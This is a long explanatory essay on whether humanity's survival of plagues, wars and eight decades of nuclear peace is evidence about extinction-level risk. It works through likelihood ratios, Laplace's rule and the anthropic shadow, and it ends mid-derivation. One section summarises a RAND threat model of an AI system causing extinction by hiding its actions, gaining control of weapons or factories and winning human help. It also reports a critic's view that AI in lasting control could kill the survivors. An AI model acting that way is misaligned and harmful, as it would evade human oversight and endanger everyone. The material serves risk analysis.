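# Whether surviving lesser disasters shows that humanity can manage extinction-level ones

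## The two readings of humanity's survival

Philosophers and policy researchers use the term existential risk for dangers that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Candidates include asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has observed a disaster of this kind, so any judgment of how humanity would cope with one has to be based on smaller disasters. Humanity has survived many of these, including plague, influenza and two world wars, which killed millions of people. Governments have also held nuclear weapons for eight decades without fighting a nuclear war.

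People draw opposite conclusions from humanity's record of surviving disasters. The reassuring reading is that humanity's institutions have adapted to dangers before, which is a reason to expect them to adapt again. The sceptical reading is that none of these disasters could have killed everyone, so surviving them is no evidence about dangers that could. Much policy depends on whether a government trusts the record enough to let a new technology fail and then correct it, or thinks it has to act before the first failure.

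### Three kinds of danger

A sub-extinction hazard is a danger that could kill very many people but would leave survivors able to continue the species. The 1918 influenza pandemic was one. An extinction-level hazard has a real chance of killing everyone if it occurs; the standard example is a large enough comet or asteroid. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers both human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If AI systems took control of the world and people could never take it back, that would be an existential catastrophe even with billions of people still alive.

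In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) made a similar distinction, sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. An endurable risk may do enormous damage, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal risk kills its victims or cripples them permanently. A life sentence is terminal for one person and genocide is terminal for a people, but existential risks are both terminal and global. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, along with major recessions and moderate global warming, but added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable.

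### The sceptical reading

Bostrom argued that people learned to deal with danger through long experience of predators, hostile tribes, poisonous food, droughts, epidemics, industrial accidents and the two world wars. Such things happened many times, and cultures adjusted by trial and error. Even the worst of them, though horrible, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", he wrote, since none settled the long-term fate of the species. Nobody can learn from an existential disaster and try again, so he concluded that humanity cannot necessarily rely on the institutions, norms and security policies that grew out of experience with lesser disasters.

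The word "necessarily" limits Bostrom's claim. He argued that the past success of these institutions does not guarantee success against existential risks, not that they are useless against them. He also had other reasons for doubt. People may find it hard to take seriously a kind of disaster they have never seen, and markets may supply too little protection because it benefits everybody, whoever pays for it. Apart from rare impacts from space, he thought, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. If he is right, humanity survived for most of its history without having to manage risks of this size.

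Nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with the sceptical reading. Bostrom counted an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk, with a substantial probability and consequences that might have been permanent. He counted an exchange between India and Pakistan as a lesser danger. By his classification, humanity lived with an existential risk during the Cold War and survived. A sceptic who counts nuclear weapons as a lesser danger, like plague and influenza, disagrees with him and needs a separate argument that a nuclear war would have left survivors.

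### The reassuring reading

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue carefully for trusting ordinary institutions. They call AI "normal" because they expect it, like electricity or the internet, to be transformative but slow to spread, and under the control of people and organisations. Their historical evidence comes from industries in which firms competed by skimping on safety, such as American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. These firms could push the cost of accidents onto workers and customers. They stopped competing this way once regulation made them bear that cost themselves.

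Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same remedy to work for AI, one sector at a time. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, pulled ahead while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit dropped out. They also describe a failure in social media, where companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm back to a product.

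Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not rest on humanity having survived plagues or the Cold War. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and for accidents with civilian AI they prefer the comparison with nuclear power, which endangered the countries that used it and never set off an arms race. They also hold that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, meaning no set of similar past events from which to estimate a frequency. Anyone who accepts that cannot estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe from humanity's record of survival, whether to reassure or to alarm. Their policy proposals centre on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm. They also expect AI systems to prove themselves in minor tasks before anyone trusts them with major ones, and their critics disagree most sharply with this expectation. The history they cite supports the narrower claim that regulators have repeatedly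 brought under control hazards that killed workers and passengers.

A more popular version appeared in April 2026, when Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes on society and industry, reviewed a century of failed prophecies in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. Between the wars, the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attacks. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the Second World War killed about seven percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki passed their prewar populations in about a decade. Later generations feared worldwide radioactive fallout, then mass starvation from overpopulation, then exhausted mines and poisoned rivers. Instead, food and metals became more abundant, and industry learned to filter its waste. Landau-Taylor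 credits "the normal operation of industry" with this, although he also says that most wealthy countries had to mandate the improvements.

He concedes that industrial technology may destroy civilisation at some point and that its power to destroy grows over time. He wants readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he allows that the failure of the popular versions may have little bearing on the more rigorous case behind them. His evidence is mostly about forecasters. A long run of false alarms is a reason to trust the next alarm less, but it doesn't show whether anybody was managing the danger or whether there was much danger.

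### What "we managed" can mean

The phrase combines three claims: that such disasters are rare, that institutions prevented them, and that societies recover from them. Each needs its own evidence. The Black Death, the plague that swept Europe in the fourteenth century, is evidence only of recovery, because no institution of the time could prevent it. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is evidence about rarity and perhaps prevention, but it cannot show that a society would recover from such a war. Institutions cleaned up rivers and city air, but only after the damage had begun.

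The claims also differ in how well they apply to extinction. Recovery needs survivors, so rebuilding after plagues or wars doesn't show that humanity could recover from a hazard that leaves nobody. Rarity is specific to each hazard, so the low frequency of large asteroid strikes is not evidence about the risk from a virus that somebody designed last year. Success at prevention could apply to extinction-level dangers if the institutions that kept one danger in check would face the next with similar tools and warning. But this claim is the hardest to establish, because a disaster can fail to happen for many reasons, including luck.

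### How large the past disasters were

The table lists past disasters alongside estimates for larger ones. The figures for the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic are the rough ranges usually given in general histories.

| Hazard | Estimated toll | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | About a third to a half of Europe | Historical estimates |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | About 1 to 5 percent of the world | Historical estimates |
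| Second World War | About 7 percent of Europe | Palladium |
| Large nuclear war today | More than 5 billion people, mostly by famine | Climate and crop modelling from 2022; disputed |
| Every nuclear warhead in the world | Catastrophic, but most likely some survivors | RAND, in Scientific American |
| Several designed pathogens, spread deliberately | Possibly close to 100 percent | RAND, in Scientific American |
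| Warming from carbon dioxide | Short of extinction | RAND, in Scientific American |
| Mass release of far stronger greenhouse gases | Possibly everyone | RAND, in Scientific American |

The figure of 5 billion depends on a long chain of assumptions. The modellers assumed that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each would strike urban targets in the United States, Russia, China and several allied countries. The blasts would kill 360 million people. Burning cities would send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, dimming the sunlight and cutting the calories from major crops by around 90 percent within three or four years. If international food trade also stopped, about 5.3 billion of the world's 6.7 billion people (the population in the 2010 data) would have no food by the end of the second year.

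The result depends heavily on the amount of soot. In the same modelling, a war between India and Pakistan leaves 255 million people without food if it produces 5 million tonnes of soot, and 2.5 billion if it produces 47 million tonnes. Even the worst case modelled leaves about a fifth of humanity with enough to live on, and Australia's wheat harvest survives fairly well.

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives no death toll of its own. Its committee did no modelling, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. The report's largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the 2022 modelling assumed, partly because the committee thought a country was more likely to fire about half its stockpile and hold back the rest. The committee found that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the choice of targets, through what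 burns and how high the smoke rises, to how harvests and markets respond. It concluded that, in the National Academies' words, gaps in data and models "fundamentally constrain" any precise estimate of the outcome.

The central dispute is about the smoke from a nuclear war. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether enough would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that institutional interests shape the views of both camps. A United Nations panel is due to report on the question in 2027.

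Landau-Taylor is more dismissive than the National Academies' committee. He cites the Canadian wildfires of 2017, whose smoke, he says, left the stratosphere much faster than the nuclear-winter models predicted. The 2022 modellers cite the same fires as evidence for their models, because sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. The fires can support both claims, because one is about how smoke rises and the other is about how long it lasts, but they do not show how much soot a burning city would produce.

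The dispute has limited bearing on the question of extinction because, on these estimates, a war would fall short of extinction whether it killed hundreds of millions of people or 5 billion. However, Bostrom noted that future arms races could produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War, and that people reduced to stone-age conditions might die out later. The wars that are plausible today are also far smaller than those studied in the 1980s, so the danger then may have been worse than the one recent models describe.

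### How hard it would be to kill everyone

The last four rows of the table come from a study at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that has long worked on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone by nuclear, biological or climatic means, not whether it would want to.

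Nuclear weapons looked insufficient to cause extinction. The world's roughly 12,000 warheads are too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and even if they hit the most flammable targets, they would raise less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Disease was a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover eventually. But the team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate near 100 percent, in which case the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. People could escape ordinary warming by moving towards the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of the most potent greenhouse gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave them nowhere to go.

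Vermeer stressed that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI system would need extinction as an objective, control over the relevant weapons or factories, and the ability to win human help, hide its actions, and keep going after society had collapsed. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that AI systems that had already taken lasting control would be in no hurry and could kill everyone who remained with quite simple means, as human regimes have done in many genocides. This counts against any estimate that assumes people would be free to scatter and hide, but it does not show that AI systems could gain such control. If they did, and people could not win it back, the existential catastrophe would already have happened, whatever became of the survivors.

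### Weighing an observation

To decide between the two readings, one has to ask how much an observation such as "humanity survived" should change anyone's mind. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A ratio of 1 means that the observation favours neither. The rule for using it is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

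The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Here is an everyday case:

Suppose the odds that a neighbour is at home are 1 to 2, and her lights are on. If the lights are four times as likely to be on when she is in as when she is out, the odds become 4 to 2, or 2 to 1. If the lights run on a timer, they are equally likely to be on either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 2.

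The sceptics are right that humanity's survival of the Black Death is weak evidence about whether human institutions are good or bad at handling deadly hazards. The plague spared half or more of Europe when no government knew how to stop it. The species was close to certain to survive on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Other facts about the plague years may be stronger evidence, such as how many people died in one town compared with the next, because those could have turned out differently and may have depended partly on what the authorities did.

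## How much a disaster that did not happen can show

People usually summarize humanity's record with dangerous technology with two facts: humanity is not extinct, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The nuclear peace is some evidence about institutions, but humanity's survival is almost none, even though people often cite the two together as if they were one piece of evidence.

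### "Humanity is not extinct"

Humanity would have survived sub-extinction hazards such as the Black Death under good or bad institutions. The likelihood ratio of survival under one versus the other is therefore about 1, so the sceptics are right that surviving these hazards is almost no evidence of good institutions.

Nuclear war is a less clear-cut case because it may have been an extinction-level hazard. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) cites a 2008 survey in which experts put the risk of human extinction through nuclear war at the equivalent of 0.011 percent a year. Humanity had a 99 percent chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945 at that rate, and a 91 percent chance at ten times that rate. Its survival therefore favours the lower rate by a ratio of only 1.08, which is too small to settle any argument. Even that evidence would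 be discounted under the reasoning in *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, because nobody could have lived to observe extinction.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

A single bomb on a single city would have ended the run of years without a nuclear attack, and plenty of people would have been alive to report it. The run is therefore evidence about prevention, whether a war would have killed a hundred thousand people or everyone. It doesn't matter here that plagues and world wars left survivors.

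To put numbers on it, suppose that every year carries the same risk of an attack, *p*, whatever happened in the years before. Then:

chance of *n* years without an attack = (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the 81 years since August 1945, three possible values of the risk give these results:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without an attack | Likelihood ratio in favour of 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.92 | 1 |
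| 1 percent | 0.44 | about 2 |
| 3 percent | 0.085 | about 11 |

A ratio of 2 is weak evidence, and although a ratio of 11 is more substantial, a strong prior opinion can still offset it. Someone who thought in 1945 that a yearly risk of 3 percent was ten times as likely as one of 0.1 percent should now think the two about equally likely. Someone who began with equal probabilities for all three values should now give the lowest 64 percent, the middle one 31 percent and the highest 6 percent. Their average estimate of the risk would fall from 1.4 percent to about 0.5 percent.

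The peaceful record favours a low annual risk of nuclear war but doesn't help explain why the risk was low. Perhaps officers and diplomats handled crises well, or fear of retaliation held leaders back, or leaders rarely saw anything to gain from using the bomb. If each explanation implies a risk of 0.1 percent a year, each gives the peaceful record a probability of 0.92, and the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. Explaining the record by luck means claiming that the risk was high and disaster happened not to strike. The record counts against extreme luck, since at 3 percent a year only about one history in twelve would have been this peaceful, but it hardly counts against moderate luck, since at 1 percent the chance of a peaceful record was nearly even.

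Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of accurate prediction, about the role of luck. Less worried participants pointed to deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the rationality of most nuclear states. More worried ones cited wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decay of arms control. The median specialist thought that six policies together, including a crisis communications network and reviews of safeguards against accidental use, would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. If that is right, institutions can substantially reduce the risk, but the estimate is the specialists' judgment and doesn't follow from the 81 years without such a catastrophe. Telling luck from good management requires evidence that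 would differ between the two, such as how false alarms and crises ended.

### Turning zero events into an estimate

Zero attacks in 81 years does not mean zero risk. The oldest method for such cases is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened *S* times in *T* trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at:

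(*S* + 1) / (*T* + 2)

With no attacks in 81 yearly trials, this is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year.

The rule rests on a strong starting assumption. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that it begins by treating every possible risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary year of war and one imaginary year of peace to the record. Before any evidence, the rule would therefore have given the first year a 50 percent chance of nuclear war. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* identifies this starting value as the reason the rule tends to exaggerate the chance of unprecedented events. Anyone who had good reason in 1945 to expect nuclear attacks to be rare should therefore end up with an estimate below 1.2 percent.

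Medical statisticians have another method, which does without a prior. They ask how high a risk could be before a clean record became surprising. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for a small trial in which no patient suffers a particular side effect:

95 percent upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the annual risk of a disaster were above about 3.6 percent, the chance of going 81 years without one would be less than 5 percent. Calculating the probability that the true risk is below 3.6 percent would require a prior, so that probability is not necessarily 95 percent. The method also assumes that the years are independent and equally risky.

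*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no harm, how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Nuclear peace does well on the first question, since nobody could overlook an attack on a city, but badly on the second. A drug company that had tested a product on 81 people without a death could not claim that the product killed fewer than one user in a thousand.

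*Time to nuclear Armageddon* (2019) starts its count in 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, because a two-sided nuclear war was impossible while only the United States had one. Using this 77-year count barely changes the numbers: the rule of succession gives about 1.3 percent, the upper limit is about 3.8 percent, and the ratio in favour of 0.1 percent over 3 percent is about 10. The starting date matters more for explanations of the peace. Fear of nuclear retaliation may explain the peace after 1949, but it cannot explain the four years before, when the United States had no such retaliation to fear. Similarly, Rethink Priorities argues that the bombings of 1945 are a poor guide to how often nuclear weapons would be used today, because Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

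### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) holds in *Severe Testing* that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. This standard is stricter than asking whether the data fit the claim. For example, a silent smoke alarm is evidence that nothing is burning only if its battery works.

If a hazard could not have killed everyone, humanity would have survived it whether or not human institutions can manage deadly hazards. Surviving it therefore does not test whether they can.

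With nuclear peace, it depends on which claim is under test:

- **The yearly risk is below 3 percent.** If this were false, there would have been at least a 91 percent chance of an attack by now. The claim has passed a fairly severe test.
- **The yearly risk is below 1 percent.** If this were false, the chance of an attack could have been as low as 56 percent. The test was mild.
- **The yearly risk is below 0.1 percent.** If this were false, the chance of an attack could have been as low as 8 percent, so the claim has hardly faced a test.
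- **Skilled institutions kept the peace.** If deterrence or indifference kept it instead, the record would look exactly the same, and the claim has faced no test.

Mayo also objects to relying on a likelihood ratio between two hypotheses when others are possible. She takes an example from her critics, in which someone observes a single white swan. The observation refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the ratio in favour of "90 percent of swans are white" over that hypothesis is infinite. Yet it does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90 percent rather than 30. The ratio of 11 for nuclear peace has the same weakness. It favours a risk of 0.1 percent over 3 percent, but a risk of 0.01 percent fits the record better still, and the hypothesis that nuclear war was impossible fits it perfectly. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that one can always invent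 a rival hypothesis on which things "just had to turn out the way they actually did".

Mayo's critics, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, hold that the strength of evidence depends only on how probable the data are under the competing hypotheses, so the severity of a test makes no difference once the result is known. The dispute matters less here than in psychology or medicine. Mayo's swan objection applies to comparisons between selected hypotheses, and spreading a prior over every possible risk, as the rule of succession does, avoids it. Under both approaches, the record of nuclear peace makes a constant risk of several percent a year look unlikely but reveals little about risks well below 1 percent.

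Research on wars between states shows that a long quiet period can occur even when the underlying risk has not fallen. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compares the relative peace since 1945, which many people take as a sign of change, with a simple model in which the rate of war stays constant. Between 1940 and 2003 there were no more than five large wars, meaning wars in the deadliest quarter of the data. Most of the model's simulated histories contained a lull at least as long and as peaceful. The model also gives a 43 percent chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War within a century. By contrast, *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) uses data from 1816 to 2007 and estimates that the size of wars probably did decline, with the turning point most likely around the two world wars. The decline may therefore be real, but the lull alone is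 weak evidence for it.

### What counts as one case

All these calculations use a year as the unit of experience, but the mathematics works with other units too. One could count technologies instead, and ask how often a dangerous technology leads to catastrophe. The same event belongs to many groups of similar events, and its estimated probability depends on which group one chooses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The table below applies the two formulas to three choices, with 30 as an arbitrary stand-in for "dozens".

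| Unit | Cases without catastrophe | Rule of succession | 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since August 1945 | 81 | 1.2 percent per year | 3.6 percent per year |
| Nuclear weapons alone | 1 | 33 percent per technology | 95 percent per technology |
| Thirty dangerous technologies | 30 | 3 percent per technology | 10 percent per technology |

For a government deciding about a new technology, the rows that count technologies are more relevant, but their figures are far apart. A single success is compatible with almost any level of risk, and this one is provisional because countries still have nuclear weapons.

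Thirty successes would be more reassuring only if all thirty technologies could have caused the catastrophe in question. Any that could not are like patients in a drug trial who never took the drug. If only two of the thirty could have caused extinction, the sample for extinction shrinks to two. The rule of succession then gives 25 percent, and the upper limit rises to 78 percent. Much of the disagreement between the reassuring and the sceptical readings is about this count. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see no useful reference class for AI risk, would presumably reject all three rows.

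Even counting by time involves a choice. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial, applies Laplace's rule and finds a 67 percent chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52 percent. They have the same data, but each has assumed a uniform prior over a different length of time. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that gives the same answer however finely one divides the period. After *T* years without the event, the chance of *t* more such years is:

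1 / (1 + *t*/*T*)

After 81 years without a nuclear attack, this again gives a risk of 1.2 percent for the next year, and an even chance of another 81 years without one. For a fixed period that includes one event, they square the expression. Moving the start back a few weeks, to the first bomb test in July 1945, and counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event therefore doubles the estimated risk for the next year to 2.4 percent. It would take decades without an attack to change the estimate as much.

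### Why the risk is not the same every year

Few people who study nuclear war believe that the risk is the same every year, though assuming so makes the arithmetic easy. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, writes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026) that the danger is concentrated in crises. He cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. In 2022, he says, American agencies put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. That estimate was conditional on an advance that might not happen, so it was not a forecast for the whole year.

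Forecasts made that autumn were lower but still far above the risk in an ordinary year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) collects several of them, because its estimate of the pace of AI had to allow for war. In early October the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months. Six weeks later another group, Good Judgment, gave 5 percent. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 much lower, at 0.35 percent, which they considered similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

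A forecast based on the record depends on whether the risk was spread evenly over the years. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and zero in every other year, the chance of 81 peaceful years was 67 percent. A constant risk of 0.5 percent a year gives the same chance, so the record is equally consistent with both. If the risk is constant, next year is as dangerous as any other. If it comes only from crises, a calm year is nearly safe, and the next confrontation like Cuba has a one in three chance of ending in war.

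The record is also an average over a period in which leaders, arsenals and alliances changed, so the danger could now be above that average. In June 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks the world's arsenals, estimated that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads, slightly fewer than a year earlier. Its director still thought the risks were rising, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*.

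### Published estimates

Because the peaceful years alone are weak evidence about the risk, researchers also ask experts and forecasters to estimate it. The table shows some of their estimates as yearly risks, mostly taken from lists in Williams and colleagues and in *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The 2024 survey asked about the period to 2045, so the table gives its answers as the equivalent constant yearly rate.

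| Event | Yearly risk | Who estimated it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear attack | 2.2 percent | Security experts, 2005 | Williams and colleagues |
| Nuclear war of any kind | 1.1 percent | Average of several kinds of evidence, 2019 | Rethink Priorities |
| Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.7 percent | Nuclear experts, 1997 | Williams and colleagues |
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.5 to 0.6 percent | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 80,000 Hours |
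| Nuclear war kills at least 1 million | 0.4 percent | Experts, 2008 | 80,000 Hours |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | 0.25 percent | Experts, 2024 | Williams and colleagues |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | 0.05 percent | Superforecasters, 2024 | Williams and colleagues |
| Nuclear war kills at least 1 billion | 0.1 percent | Experts, 2008 | Rethink Priorities |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, and a single bomb is more likely than a war that kills a billion people. But the forecasters also disagree about the same event. In 2024, the median expert thought a catastrophe with 10 million deaths was five times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

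Estimates can differ far more on narrow questions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent track records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. The forecasters had no history of similar attacks to work from, so their good records on other questions did not ensure that they would agree.

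Bunn stresses that even small yearly risks add up. A risk of one in a thousand a year amounts to nearly 10 percent over a century. Antena 3's *Un fizician Nobel avertizează* reports that in 2026 the Nobel physicist David Gross put the risk of nuclear war at roughly 2 percent a year, which amounts to about a 50 percent chance within 35 years. Gross thinks the danger has grown since the Cold War, so the past decades without a nuclear war do not refute his figure.

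The 81 years without a nuclear attack also don't rule out the highest figure in the table, 2.2 percent a year. At that rate, a run that long would still happen about one time in six. The security experts of 2005 gave a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None came, but even if their estimate was exactly right, there was a four in five chance of no attack.

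## Whether being alive to ask distorts the record

Estimates based on the nuclear peace assume that the 81 years since 1945 are a fair sample of how a nuclear-armed world turns out. Some philosophers doubt this. If a war in 1962 had killed everyone, nobody would be counting peaceful years now. People who look back over their own history always find that they survived it, so a reassuring record may only reflect that somebody is alive to read it. If so, the nuclear peace, which is the best evidence that humanity can prevent extinction-level disasters, does not support that conclusion.

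### The anthropic shadow

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that events able to sterilise a planet are very rare. They called such reassurance "a false sense of security", because observers will only ever find themselves on a planet that has escaped, however often planets are destroyed. Earth's long survival did not seem to them to rule out even the possibility that catastrophes sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extraordinarily lucky.

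Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that does not depend on whether Earth has been lucky, and chose the date it formed. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would stay intact for that long, and almost all intelligent species would live on planets that formed much earlier. Using a model of planet formation, they concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes strike a habitable planet no more than about once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this works only if catastrophes prevent planets from forming as effectively as they destroy existing ones, which need not be true. Either way, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, the bound does not cover nuclear war and other man-made disasters, because these become possible only after someone invents the technology.

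*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses its title to name the past disasters that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers, and the bias this is said to cause. Its main example is a supervolcano. Suppose a huge eruption has a one in two chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like this, about 500 have an eruption, and people survive on about 50 of those. The other 500 have no eruption. Of the 550 planets where anybody is left to study geology, only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times as high as the one survivors find.

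This factor grows without limit as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They applied the argument mainly to natural hazards, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares. For example, a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years would have left no one to find its crater, so they did not find the absence of such a crater reassuring.

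### Why the bias may cancel out

Thomas (2024) gives the fullest reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk, because what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have. The fact that they could not have had different evidence does not matter in itself.

Thomas thinks two familiar analogies have misled people. In one, Sarah fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns nothing about the smaller ones. In the other, David finds ten people over 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he went looking for centenarians and would have found some whether or not the diet was healthy.

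Both verdicts depend on how the sample came about. Suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed her net to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. If David had chosen his ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would be impressive evidence for the diet. In each case the observer could not have seen anything else, but the reason (the size of the holes, the age of the group) is itself informative. Thomas holds that humanity's survival is informative in the same way.

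To show this he uses a model called Supervolcano. Each generation on Earth faces the same unknown chance of an eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack belongs to a late generation. He knows that no eruption so far was fatal, and he can count the others in the rocks. Thomas claims that if the history is long enough, Jack should be confident that the true rate is close to the one he observes, exactly as if he were estimating the bias of a coin. The argument has three steps:

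- **(A)** Long survival is evidence that the rate of eruptions is low.
- **(B)** Given that life survived, the observed frequency is evidence of a true rate higher than the observed one.
- **(C)** The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide after all.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose there have been eleven generations and one eruption, nine in ten eruptions are fatal, and Jack is deciding whether the chance of an eruption in each generation is one in two or one in eleven.

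| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in eleven generations | 0.0014 | 0.39 | about 280 for the lower rate |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 0.39 | 0.099 | about 4 for the higher rate |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | about 72 for the lower rate |

The middle row contains the anthropic shadow. If Jack takes his survival as given, a single eruption is evidence for the higher rate. But survival was much more probable at the lower rate, and combining the two gives a ratio of 72. One head in eleven coin tosses would give the same ratio if the two possible chances of heads equaled the two eruption rates. The ratios match because the chance of surviving one eruption is one in ten at either rate, so it cancels out.

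The factor of 5.5 is therefore correct for predicting what survivors will find if the rate is already known, but Jack is trying to infer the rate from what he found. Thomas compares the mistake of using the factor for this to base-rate neglect, in which a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

Thomas also imagines a Martian named Jill, who faces no volcanoes and studies Earth from a distance. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption. Yet the two can know all the same facts about Earth's history and differ only in who they are. Thomas sees no reason why that should affect how often volcanoes erupt, so if the long safe period is evidence for Jill, it is also evidence for Jack.

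*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) gives a more practical version. You pick one of two guns at random, not knowing which is which. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger at your own head, survive, and must then play a second round with either gun. If survival taught you nothing, you would have no reason to prefer either one. But people who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, and people who swap survive both about one time in a thousand. Jonas Moss, who at first defended the anthropic shadow in the comments, conceded over this case. He agreed that it looked incoherent to take survival for granted when learning about the risk but not when acting on it.

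Thomas's reply assumes that Jack and Jill should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Thomas finds this assumption compelling but admits that it is contentious, and the best remaining way to defend the anthropic shadow is to challenge it.

### How far the nuclear record is censored

Nuclear war differs from Jack's volcanoes because most of the possible disasters would have left people to report them. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a nuclear war, *e* the chance that such a war kills everyone, and *n* the number of years. Each year ends in one of three ways: no war, a war with survivors, or a war that nobody survives. People alive today can take for granted only that the last of these never happened. Their chance of finding a peaceful record is therefore:

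chance of no war, given survival = ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *pe*))^*n*

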